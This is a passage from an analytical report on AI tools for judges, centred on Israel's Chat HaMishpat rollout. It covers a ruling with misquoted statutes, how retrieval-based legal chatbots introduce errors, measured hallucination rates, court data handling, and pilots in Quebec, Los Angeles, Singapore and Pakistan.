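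Shempel's ruling shows why reasons matter even when the result is right. He told Cohen that he had broken a three-day rule, which does not exist in the 2008 text. Cohen, who heads a marketing platform, could reasonably conclude that his company may keep emailing people for three business days after they unsubscribe. The spokesperson's assurance about the outcome does not address this. The error could also spread to other cases, because another registrar could cite this ruling just as Shempel cited one of his own earlier spam rulings.

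### Whether busy judges will check

Shempel's nine-page ruling quotes section 30A six times and refers to four other court decisions. Checking all of these properly might take half an hour. At that rate, a judge with 1,500 open cases would need 750 hours, although many cases end without a reasoned ruling. Complying with the code therefore uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. It will be hardest for the judges with the most open cases, who also have the most to gain from the tool.

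Courts can reduce this burden by having a legal assistant, or even ordinary software, compare quotations with the statutes, since that work is mechanical. The judge could then consider whether the provision supports the conclusion. Checking a summary of testimony is harder to delegate because someone has to read the testimony.

Judges also face less pressure to check citations than lawyers, who have been fined for unverified ones. CTech described an Israeli case in which the judge took a severe view of a lawyer who had put AI-generated summaries in quotation marks, which imply exact words, and referred the matter to the Courts Administration's legal department. Calcalist reported no comparable step against Shempel. Courts will find it difficult to keep fining lawyers for this kind of error if they only express regret when a registrar makes it.

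### How much an appeal can correct

The spokesperson also said that the parties could appeal. An appeal is the usual remedy for a judge's mistakes, and it can succeed even when the sum is small. A case digest from Tel Aviv University describes a spam claim that began in a small claims court and reached the Supreme Court, which accepted the plaintiff's appeal in December 2018.

The remedy was of limited use in Ashir's case. The losing side had 30 days from receiving the ruling to ask the Tel Aviv District Court for permission to appeal. That period had almost certainly expired by the time Calcalist's article appeared, after the Supreme Court's decision of late March. Cohen would also have had little reason to pursue 7,000 shekels through another court when the result was probably correct. Appeals correct wrong outcomes, so false reasoning will usually stay in a ruling if its outcome is right.

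law.co.il advises organisations to let people challenge AI-assisted decisions before a human being, even if a human being took part in the original decision. The courts already offer this, with the limits just described. The second look is only independent, however, if the appeal judge goes back to the sources. A judge who puts the same question to the same tool may get the same wrong answer.

### The Council of Europe's work on the same questions

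The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), an advisory body of the Council of Europe, spent 2026 preparing an opinion on AI in judicial decisions. In a February questionnaire, CCJE (2026) asked its members, among other things, whether any law, court rule or official guidance defined AI for the judiciary, and whether judges and the people who assist them used it. It requested brief descriptions, including of what happens in practice, instead of extracts from legislation. CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) followed on 30 March.

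A working group then prepared the text with the help of a British expert, John Sorabji. According to the Council of Europe's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion* (2026), the June meeting in Brussels covered how AI could improve efficiency, how to protect the independence of judges and their decisions, and how to train judges to use AI. The CCJE was due to adopt the opinion in Strasbourg between 23 and 25 November. The opinion would be advisory, and Israel is not a member of the Council of Europe.

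Both the Israeli code and the European draft allow judges to use AI as long as it doesn't compromise their independence. The Israeli code is more specific about drafting because it specifies what the user should check. It also requires disclosure, which the note on the Brussels meeting does not list among the topics. The Europeans gave more attention to training, which Calcalist's account of the Israeli code does not mention. Training could help a good deal with errors like Shempel's, since registrars won't see a reason to check a quotation against the real statute unless they know that a language model can change the wording.

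The Council of Europe had also addressed the courts as institutions. In December 2025, its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), which produces the comparative court statistics, adopted the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*.

Spain, which is a member, has gone further on enforcement. Since 28 January 2026, an instruction from the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, has allowed AI only as a support tool under real, conscious and effective human control. AI may not decide cases, assess facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law on its own. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* describes disciplinary proceedings against a judge who drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and forgot to delete his questions from it. The official handling the case proposed a fifteen-day suspension and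 a 501-euro fine. The prosecutor's office wanted the case dropped because it saw no disciplinary offence. The council's disciplinary commission had yet to decide between them.

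## The rollout of Chat HaMishpat, from May 2026

If the courts kept to their plan, judges and legal assistants had Chat HaMishpat about three months after the code appeared. A limited search in Hebrew and English did not find the May 2026 announcement itself. It also found no account of who built the tool, what it cost, how the courts piloted it, what it can do, which language model it runs on, where it keeps data, or how well it has worked since. The number of users and the one-month target are therefore less certain than the rulings and statistics described so far.

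### Who the 1,650 users are

The figure of 1,650 covers judges and legal assistants together. Israel has about 800 judges. An undated information sheet from Israel's judiciary for law trainees puts the number of legal assistants at about 700.

That makes about 1,500. Registrars could account for most of the rest, since the judges' AI code covers them too. The sheet also mentions about 130 trainees, who would nearly fill the gap, but the figures are too rough for a close match to mean much.

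Roughly four in ten of the intended users are legal assistants, who do not decide cases. A language model is most obviously useful for the research and drafting they do, and they may well use the tool more than the judges do. A judge could then sign a text that came partly from Chat HaMishpat without ever having used the tool. In such a case, the code's duty to disclose AI use would work only if the assistant had told the judge about it.

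There are also fewer assistants than judges, so if some judges have two, others must share one or work without one. A judge without an assistant can benefit most from the tool but has nobody to help check its output.

### The "Legal Chat" presented in Haifa

DRA, a research lab at the University of Haifa, has an undated listing titled *Presentation of "Legal Chat"* for a talk by Shiri Lang, a lawyer at the Courts Administration. "Legal Chat" is probably Chat HaMishpat, because the name is a natural English translation and Lang works for the body that would have been responsible for introducing the tool.

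The main reason for doubt is that a court system might also build a chatbot for the public, for example to explain to people without lawyers how to file a small claim. The lab met a small claims group from the Courts Administration at an opening event. The page for another talk, DRA's *Projects Involving Technology in Israeli Courts and Tribunals*, given by a Justice Ministry lawyer, links to that event.

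Even if Lang was presenting the judges' tool, the talk would show only that the Courts Administration had discussed the tool with academics, not that the lab helped to build or test it.

### From an idea to a one-month deadline

The courts moved fairly quickly for a large public body. According to JNS's *Israel mulls AI assistance for courts*, Judge Spitzer's conversation with the American AI specialist was in July 2023, less than three years before the planned rollout. The code of ethics sensibly came first, but it preceded the rollout by only two months, which left little time to see how judges applied the rules before many more judges had an AI tool.

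Israel reported to the Council of Europe that it had allocated 38.2 million euros to court computerisation in 2022, which gives some idea of what the courts could afford. It apparently spent 29.1 million of this, about 5% of all spending on the courts. Israel explained that the courts had received large additional sums that year for technology, including an upgrade of Net HaMishpat, online dispute resolution, digital investigation files and the recording of hearings.

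The examples did not include AI, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Some of the projects would still help an AI tool, because a program can summarise an investigation file or a hearing only from a digital record. If Israel did leave about a quarter of the money unspent, funding was not the only obstacle to new court technology.

Giving users access within a month was realistic. The courts would have had to add about 80 users per working day, which is easy with software that opens in a browser.

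Training is harder to fit in. In 2022, according to the Council of Europe, Israeli judges attended an average of 5.2 live training sessions each and other court staff 2.2, compared with European medians of 1.9 and 0.4. Even at that rate, a month of the normal programme, with every session about AI, would have reached fewer than half of the judges and about a fifth of the staff. To train everyone in person before they started, the courts would have needed many extra sessions.

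A recorded lesson or written guide could have reached all 1,650 people in time. That may be enough to show them where to type a question, but it is probably a poor way to teach them to notice misquoted statutes like those in the January ruling on marketing emails.

### Access to case files

The tool's name suggests that users type in questions and get written answers. It is unclear from the name whether the answers draw only on legislation and case law or also on the case file. A tool limited to legislation and case law would mostly save time on legal research. One that also reads the file could summarise the parties' claims or put events in order, and would save far more time in a system where judges have to find the facts themselves.

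If the tool is connected to Net HaMishpat, it could open the filings directly. Otherwise, a judge or assistant would have to upload them, which takes time, and they could leave one out by mistake. That is a danger because the summary would look complete even with a document missing.

Programs usually exchange data of this kind through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one system uses to request information from another. On 31 May 2026 a member of the public asked the Courts Administration to grant API access to Net HaMishpat and publish the technical documentation. The legal adviser's office responded in *Reply to Your Request for API Access to Net HaMishpat* (2026). The request suggests that outsiders had neither at the time. If Chat HaMishpat does have a direct connection, outside researchers would have difficulty examining how it works.

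### What lawyers thought of AI at the time

Lawyers were adopting AI without trusting it much when the tool was due to be rolled out in May 2026. That month, the business information company CofaceBDi surveyed 110 Israeli law firms. Dobrovitsky reported in July that 83% of them said they would adopt AI widely, but only 9% trusted it to a very great extent. Of the firms, 76% worried about legal errors, 34% about clients' confidentiality and 28% about their own income.

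These are law firms' views of AI in general. Judges may see it differently because courts, unlike firms, have no competitors that could take their clients by using AI. The firms' main worry also applies to judges, probably more strongly, since an error in a ruling takes effect unless someone appeals.

The firms also thought AI was more likely to replace lawyers in property matters, debt enforcement, standard contracts and small claims. They expected less change in family law, criminal law and complex litigation, which depend more on personal contact and court appearances. Courts might likewise use the tool most in routine cases. But small claims litigants seldom have a lawyer to catch a mistake, so there may be nobody to check the result in a case that seems simple enough for AI.

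The introduction to Dobrovitsky's article claimed that AI was already cutting the work of judges and lawyers from days to minutes. This is plausible for a first summary of a long file, but much less plausible for a finished ruling, because the code requires checking.

### The work of legal assistants

Of the firms surveyed, 49% expected to have fewer trainees by 2030, and almost 60% thought AI would hurt junior lawyers. Avishay Klein, who heads the privacy, cyber and AI department at Barnea Jaffa Lande, told law students that within two years nobody would need trainees. He argued that a trainee can no longer spend three days summarising material that a program can summarise in seconds, and that firms would want young lawyers who could do a lawyer's work from their first day.

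Legal assistants in the courts do much of the same work, but the tool seems unlikely to threaten their jobs in the short term. A law firm with less work per case may cut staff, but a court system with a long backlog can move its assistants to the next case.

Their work would probably change, though. Keren Reichbach Segal, a partner at the law firm Gornitzky, said that lawyers would increasingly need to write good instructions for AI, criticise its output and exercise legal judgment. An assistant who used to spend a day summarising a file might spend an hour checking the tool's summary against the file. This is a good use of time if an hour is enough to find what the summary left out. Someone who has written many summaries knows where to look for important details, but new assistants who start with Chat HaMishpat may get less of that practice.

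## How a chatbot answers from a case file, and where errors enter

The Courts Administration does not appear to have published the design of Chat HaMishpat, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembles similar tools. Most of those tools combine a language model with retrieval, in which software finds passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Magesh, Surani and colleagues call this an "open-book" setting in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). A model given a judgment can copy a year from the text instead of producing a plausible one from its training.

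In an invented case, a flat owner in Haifa sues a contractor for finishing a renovation late and leaving a leaking roof. The 300-page file includes the pleadings, the contract, an engineer's report and the transcript of a hearing. The judge asks the tool when the contractor had to finish.

### From scanned pages to text

A document exported from a word processor already contains text, but a scanned contract is only an image, so software has to recognise the characters before the chatbot can use them. If the software misreads one digit, it can change a deadline.

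Text recognition software can also read every letter correctly and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten text recognition systems on 570 difficult documents from industry. In one example, a contract gave a delivery time of 60 days, with an earlier figure of 90 crossed out. The software left out the line through the 90 and produced "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model could not determine which figure applied, and its answer attributed the conflict to a drafting error.

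When crossing-out, colour or underlining carried meaning, the systems read documents with 82.9% accuracy, but only 52.8% of the answers based on their output were correct. On watermarked pages, reading accuracy was 80.5%, yet 90.2% of the answers were correct because the model could fill the gaps from context. A supplier's figure for reading accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answers. This matters in civil cases, where contracts with crossed-out terms are common exhibits.

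### Cutting up the file and searching it

The software then cuts the text into passages, often a few hundred words long. A cut can separate a rule from its exception, or a paragraph from the heading that shows which party wrote it. Developers can reduce the problem by letting passages overlap and labelling each one with its document and author.

To index the passages by meaning, another model turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the judge's question. A common measure of how well a question q matches a passage p is:

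similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same positions in the two lists, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the lists when pictured as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software gives the model only the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten.

Suppose clause 7 of the Haifa contract sets a deadline of 1 March, and an annex sixty pages later moves it to 1 May. If the annex comes eleventh in the ranking, the model never receives it. The tool will answer "1 March" and support it with an accurate quotation and a working link.

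A passage can score high without being relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned a real case decided by another judge, probably because the short decision used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

Older search methods match words instead of meanings, and they are not obviously worse. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared the two approaches. On questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, 20.1% of GPT-5's answers contained an error or unsupported statement after a word search, against 36.2% after a search by meaning. With the smaller model Mixtral, on questions about Luxembourg's civil code, the word search did much worse, with such faults in 41.1% of answers against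 13.7%. A court would therefore have to test the combination it plans to use.

### Writing the answer

Even when the model has the right passages, it can misstate them. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, gave models the relevant documents directly in one condition, but Gemini's answers scored only 0.58 out of 1 for accuracy.

One typical error is to report a party's claim as fact. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's AI research tool, it answered that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

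Leaving "the plaintiff claims" out of a summary is probably the most dangerous error for a judge who finds the facts, because lawyers write pleadings to sound like fact. "The roof leaked from the first rain" could be the engineer's finding or the flat owner's allegation, and without that attribution the judge may not notice that the parties dispute the point.

The tools also presented some rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. Westlaw's tool did this with the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Robers v. United States*.

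### What a link proves

Many tools link their answers to sources. A working link shows that the document exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Magesh and colleagues therefore scored whether an answer was correct separately from whether its sources supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

The Ramat Gan municipality cited a real judgment for terms that never appeared in it, which by this standard was as much a hallucination as its invented circular. Magesh and colleagues thought such references could be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test for detecting such errors and also describes confident claims whose citations don't support them as a frequent failure in legal writing.

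A missing citation can also be a warning. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled judgment without citing the judgment, so users had no source to open for the statements that most needed checking. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out those that its database had flagged as overruled.

### Omissions

The links in a summary can't lead a reader to a fact that the summary left out. Evidence from medicine suggests that having a second model compare the summary with the file is a poor way to find such omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of having a model check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. The test used 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. When the error was an added or altered fact,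 the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%.

Changing the wording of the instructions did not make the checks usable. They worked better when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still missed most omissions, finding 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

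Legal summaries may have the same problem. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of models for judicial work, used a Supreme Court case about a mortgage contract that was void because a party lacked the capacity to decide. One small model accepted a summary that gave the right result but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Another accepted a summary that wrongly described the Supreme Court as agreeing with the lower court.

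In the Haifa case, a legal assistant could list each claim, defence and exhibit from the pleadings before opening the summary, then check whether the summary includes each one. This takes time, but the assistant knows what to look for.

### Giving the model the whole file

A tool can give the model the entire file instead of retrieving passages. At roughly 300 words a page, the Haifa file has about 90,000 words, which several current models can take in at once. The model would then receive the annex along with everything else.

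*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared the two methods on 324 matched pairs of answers. The model answered correctly 73.1% of the time with the full documents and 65.4% of the time with retrieval. In 52 pairs only the full-document answer was correct, and in 27 only the retrieval answer was. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with the full documents.

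Long inputs require more computation and bring in more irrelevant material. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), the work of relating every part of a text to every other part grows with the square of its length, so doubling the length of a file roughly quadruples that work. The article concludes that full texts work better when the evidence is spread across many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence sits in a few places, provided that the search finds them.

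Summarizing a case file requires material from throughout the file, while a question about a statute can usually be answered from one or two provisions. A sensible court tool might therefore read the whole file but use retrieval for legislation and case law, which are far too large to read in full.

### What Hebrew and access to case law add

Hebrew makes several of these steps harder. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents, found Hebrew among the hardest languages for every model tested. The best text recognition is often specialised. *DictaRashi* (Shmidman, Taurog and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on over a million corrected lines in Rashi script, a typeface found in rabbinic books. The program got 3.38% of words wrong, or about ten on a page of 300 words. It beat the leading general language models and the best of 31 other public Hebrew models for the same software,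 which got 11.86% wrong. Courts use ordinary modern print, which should be easier, but handwritten notes and old land documents may not be.

Searching is also harder in Hebrew, because the words for "and", "the" and "in" attach to the next word and legal writing uses many abbreviations. Sela and Schler (2023) prepared judgments for computer analysis in *Israeli Supreme Court Database 1997-2022 and Beyond*. They had to unify five ways of writing "court", and they grouped the masculine and feminine forms of "plaintiff", "appellant" and "applicant" under one label. A simple word search for one of these forms would miss the others.

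Language models process text in small pieces, and a model trained mainly on English tends to break Hebrew words into many of them. A Hebrew file is therefore longer for the model and takes more computation to process. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) describes a model whose vocabulary was enlarged for Hebrew.

Another difficulty is that much Israeli case law is in subscription databases, which general AI models cannot search directly. Barnea Jaffa Lande say this of the case law as a whole, but many Supreme Court decisions are on the court's website, which Sela and Schler used to build their collection. It covers 249,115 cases opened between 1997 and 2022 and has the full text of a decision for 198,176. The court had not made decisions in the other cases public, sometimes because judges had classified them as confidential.

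The courts' own tool could avoid this problem, since the Courts Administration already stores the rulings. But the stored rulings may not show which of them are still good law. Lexis+ AI's supplier runs a large legal database, yet the tool presented one Californian rule as valid and cited the judgment that had overturned it. Court data also contain clerical errors. Sela and Schler found cases that had apparently ended before they began, because someone had entered a wrong date. A tool that builds a timeline from such records would repeat the mistake.

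### Measured error rates

The 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues remains the best known, though the products have changed since. The researchers registered 202 questions about American law before testing, put them to three commercial tools and GPT-4, and scored the answers by hand. The commercial tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still in 17% to 33% of answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool about 42%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them.

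In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI tested three legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI on 200 research questions. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of each other. Alexi, which supplied one of the legal tools, reported through Business Wire that its tool scored 80% for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Ryan Scott of the news site Legal Cheek wrote that the lawyers did better on questions that required deeper nuance.

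The lawyers' score is a reminder that the legal assistants who would otherwise do this work also make mistakes. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major supplier took part and then withheld its results, so the suppliers' scores may make the industry look better than it is.

Das and colleagues combined two search methods with four language models and put 317 questions to the eight resulting systems. They split every answer into single claims and compared each claim with a reference answer that experts had validated. A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many answers. On questions about the GDPR, only 1.5% of the best system's claims were wrong or unsupported, but it made about 18 claims per answer, so a fifth of its answers contained at least one such claim.

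| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | 202 questions on American law | 17–33% of the commercial tools' answers hallucinated |
| Vals AI, 2025 | 200 legal research questions | Alexi 80% accurate, lawyers 71% |
| Das and colleagues, 2026 | 317 questions on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code | 1.2–17.9% of claims and 8–48% of answers affected |
| *CanLegalRAGBench*, 2026 | Canadian case law | Estimated hallucination rate of 8–29% |

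The rows are not directly comparable because the tests count different things. The figures from Das and colleagues also need some caution. Their stricter rate counts only claims that contradict the reference answer, so it should never be higher than their broader rate, but for several systems it is, mostly on the civil code. The weakest models they tested were also small and already old, so the upper ends of their ranges are weak evidence about a good current tool.

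They also found that, in a separate set of 142 questions written by hand, those that contained a false assumption produced many errors. If the judge in Haifa asks when the contractor admitted the delay, the tool may supply a date even if he never admitted it, so it is safer to ask whether he did.

None of these tests used Hebrew or a full court file, so the error rate for a Hebrew summary of a 300-page file could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

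### Fifty references in one summary

Suppose the tool summarises the Haifa file with 50 references to its pages and to case law, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. That is close to the best claim-level rates that Das and colleagues measured. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 references are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

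If each reference in a 50-reference summary has a 2% chance of being wrong, the summary contains one wrong reference on average. Halving the error rate to 1% still leaves a 39% chance of at least one wrong reference, and the rate has to fall to about 0.1% before that chance drops below 5%.

Real errors tend to cluster, since one misread page can spoil several references, so a summary is less likely to contain an error than the formula predicts. For Das and colleagues' best GDPR system, the formula predicts errors in about 24% of answers, and they found errors in 20%. That difference is too small to make checking unnecessary.

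Using a summary with 50 references could save a judge about four of the ten hours it takes to read a 300-page file at two minutes a page. Checking the references takes 50 minutes at one minute each, if every link opens at the right passage of the file, but 140 minutes if ten of them are to judgments that take ten minutes each to read. The judge will also want to read the main documents in full, partly to notice omissions. With 100 such pages and 20 minutes for the summary itself, the total is six hours. In a small claims file of 30 pages, reading everything takes an hour, so a summary may hardly be worth checking.

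Checking only a sample of the references saves time but will probably miss a single error. If one of the 50 references is wrong, a random sample of ten will include it only one time in five.

A program could do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources step by step. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were mistaken. A legal assistant could use such a program to decide where to start, but it would miss some errors, so the assistant would still have to open the references it didn't flag.

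### Where the data go

A tool that reads case files sends a copy of their text to the computer that runs the language model. That computer may belong to the court, to a cloud company under contract or to the provider of a public chatbot. Using its own servers gives a court the most control but requires equipment and specialists. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract needs to specify which country the data stay in, who can read them, how long the company keeps them and whether it may train models on them.

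The search index is another copy, since it contains the passages themselves. If a judge seals a file or the court deletes a document, the index has to change too. The software must also check each user's permissions before it searches. Otherwise a question in one case could bring up a passage from a closed family case in another court.

Logs of questions and answers are harder to handle because there are good reasons both to keep and to delete them. A court needs them to investigate an error like the misquoted statutes in the spam ruling and to establish what the AI contributed. But they may show what a judge thought about a witness weeks before the ruling. A record of judges' private questions would reveal far more than published judgments do, and Sela and Schler wanted researchers to obtain ethics approval even for data on published judgments, partly because others could analyse judges'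 behaviour and use the results to manipulate later proceedings.

Others may also demand to see such logs. American courts have disagreed over whether litigants' conversations with chatbots about their own cases must be disclosed. Amiram Gil (2026) reported in Globes that a New York court ordered the disclosure of a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude, while a Texas court protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Israeli courts may soon face the same question. Those rulings concern litigants, and there is a much stronger case for keeping a judge's working notes secret. Still, a court would do well to decide before the first request who may read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. It could, for example, keep them under the control of the judge's chambers until the time for an appeal has passed, and open them earlier only to investigate a specific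 error.

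## What trials and experiments show about AI help for judges

Israel's plan to ease caseloads with Chat HaMishpat is based on the assumptions that the tool saves time and that the judge still decides. Several foreign courts have tried similar tools, but most have published little about how much time the tools saved. The evidence on whether judges stay independent of such tools comes largely from psychology experiments, often with people who are not judges.

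### Quebec's pilot

The Superior Court of Québec, the province's general trial court, tested nine AI assistants for 98 days, from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. Some of its judges were already using ChatGPT and similar programs on their own, according to its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), and the court wanted to offer them something safer. Forty-two judges volunteered. The court grouped them by field of law, region and comfort with technology, then randomly drew 22, about 11% of its judges, from these groups.

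Each assistant had one job. One revised texts, one translated between French and English, and four looked up provisions in particular statutes. The others corrected citations, searched an internal handbook on family law and solved computer problems. The court set them up to refuse requests to draft judgments, help with decisions, interpret the law or summarise long texts. It also told judges not to enter confidential information from pending cases, because it could not guarantee that all processing would stay in Canada. The pilot therefore left out help with getting through long case files, which might save an Israeli judge the most time.

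The judges used the assistants in 893 sessions, or about three per judge per week. More than half of the sessions were with the writing assistant. The court wrote that use of every assistant had grown, but its own figures show that use of the Criminal Code assistant fell 15% and use of the bankruptcy assistant fell 45%.

After two months, the court asked the judges whether they were saving time, but it did not time any tasks. Of the 17 who answered, 29% reported significant savings, 47% moderate savings and 12% little or very little. Yet 65% felt that their workload had stayed the same. Both can be true, since judges may spend the time they save on the next case.

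Better evidence comes from six judges who lost access before the trial ended. Only two noticed a gap in tasks they had been doing with AI. A judge who had been saving several hours a week would surely have missed the tool. The court attributed this to the judges not yet having fully adopted it.

Only one of the six judges who lost access called the experience positive, compared with all seven who had access throughout and five of the six who started late. The court concluded that uninterrupted access matters more than an early start. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only six or seven judges, and losing access may itself have made one group's answers more negative.

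The court had planned a control group without AI but dropped it because weekly meetings and individual support for the participants took too much work. It acknowledged this as a weakness, along with the short trial, the small sample and the likelihood that volunteers were keener on technology than their colleagues.

It did test the quality of the answers, with 90 questions that its own staff wrote and scored. The four statute assistants quoted the relevant provision word for word every time, but their answers were complete in only 50% to 80% of cases. A statute assistant like these could have prevented the misquotations in Senior Registrar Shempel's spam ruling. The citation assistant invented the first name of a journal author.

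The Superior Court of Québec documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all the sessions and tests, a count that includes only the errors somebody noticed. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), a shorter summary of the results, explains that neither the court's leadership nor the justice ministry could read the judges' conversations, so the court depended on the judges to report errors.

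Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% said the assistants helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and 63% wanted the court to offer the assistants to all judges. But 47% said the answers needed significant checking. For legal research, 71% of those asked earlier preferred a separate tool from a Quebec legal information centre.

The pilot also showed how much technical work such tools need. Before the launch, Microsoft updated the assistants' language model, which changed their behaviour. The court had to retest all nine assistants and start several weeks late. It had no AI specialists of its own, and its first recommendation was to hire some. A similar delay in Israel could easily have used up the month planned for the rollout.

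### Los Angeles, Singapore and Brazil

The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing a tool that does much more of the judge's work. Learned Hand, made by a company of the same name, condenses hundreds of pages of filings and drafts tentative rulings, which judges give the parties before a final decision. It can imitate a judge's style from writing samples. About six civil judges have access, and they must review and edit a draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* put the cost at just over $300,000 for a pilot running into early 2027. That is about $50,000 per judge, though the price per judge would presumably fall in a larger rollout.

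Hoodline's *LA Superior Court Pilots Learned Hand AI For Judges* (2026) reports that the court promised to evaluate the accuracy, transparency and usefulness of Learned Hand before expanding its use. The court did not list time saved, although saving time is the main reason for having the tool. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, said that courts in ten states already used it, which shows that courts are willing to buy the tool but not that it speeds up their work.

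Singapore has given AI summaries of case documents to the magistrates of its Small Claims Tribunals since September 2025. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* mentioned expected efficiency gains and extensive testing, but gave no figures for either. The plan was to let litigants use the tool too, from November 2025. If they see the same summary as the magistrate, they can point out what it missed.

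Brazil's courts build their own generative AI systems, under rules that sort uses by risk and forbid some of them, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of Brazil, China and the United States, mentions court systems that can cut case processing time by more than half. It cites IBM, which sells AI systems, for this figure and does not link it to Brazil. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, belonged to the group that worked on Brazil's rules for generative AI in courts, so she knows the subject well but is not a neutral observer.

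In June 2026, ministers announced AI assistants for the Crown Court in England, which tries serious crimes. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted that nobody had developed the technology yet.

### Pakistan's randomised trial

The strongest evidence that AI can help courts close more cases comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judicial academy to build a chatbot for trial judges, also called JudgeGPT. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searched about 129,000 judgments and statutes, and linked its answers to the passages it used.

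The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges who had enrolled in a course into three groups:

- 1,197 got the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work.
- 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 got only the general course.

The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges who got the chatbot and this training logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about ten times for those who got the chatbot and the general course. Giving people only an account, as a one-month rollout might do, would probably lead to much less use.

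Because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district rather than by judge, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the chatbot and the training in spring 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, the courts resolved 1,848 more cases that year than they otherwise would have, an increase of 6.3%. The rate of appeals within the district courts did not rise.

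But an effect this large is hard to believe. If training a fifth of the judges raises a district's output by 6.3%, and all of the gain comes from those judges, each of them must be resolving almost a third more cases. That is about 36 more a month, since the average judge in the trial decided 115. But trained judges each sent the chatbot only about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or some 20 a month, which is unlikely to save enough time for that many extra cases.

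Other explanations are possible. Trained judges may have helped their colleagues, and a second group received the chatbot in autumn 2024, before the year's figures closed. Districts where many judges volunteered may have been improving anyway. The researchers drew lots among the volunteers, but they did not control how many judges volunteered in each district. They accounted for the number of judges and vacancies, and found little difference between the districts' earlier trends. It is reasonable to believe that the chatbot and training helped, but the 6.3% is not a reliable guide to what would happen elsewhere.

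Judges with the chatbot reported spending about as many hours on research and administration as the others in the trial, so any benefit came from handling more cases. This would suit a court system with a backlog. Israel would probably gain less than Pakistan because many Israeli judges have legal assistants, while Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and they have little help with research and drafting.

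Evidence on the quality of the rulings is weaker. A language model compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. But this covered only 259 judges, who had submitted the rulings themselves, and the difference could be due to chance. Reversals by higher courts would be a better test, but it will take years to have enough of them.

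The chat logs give more reason to doubt that the judge still decides. In almost 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge. These judges could still have rejected its answer, but they had asked the model to do the core of their job.

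### Does a draft sway the judge?

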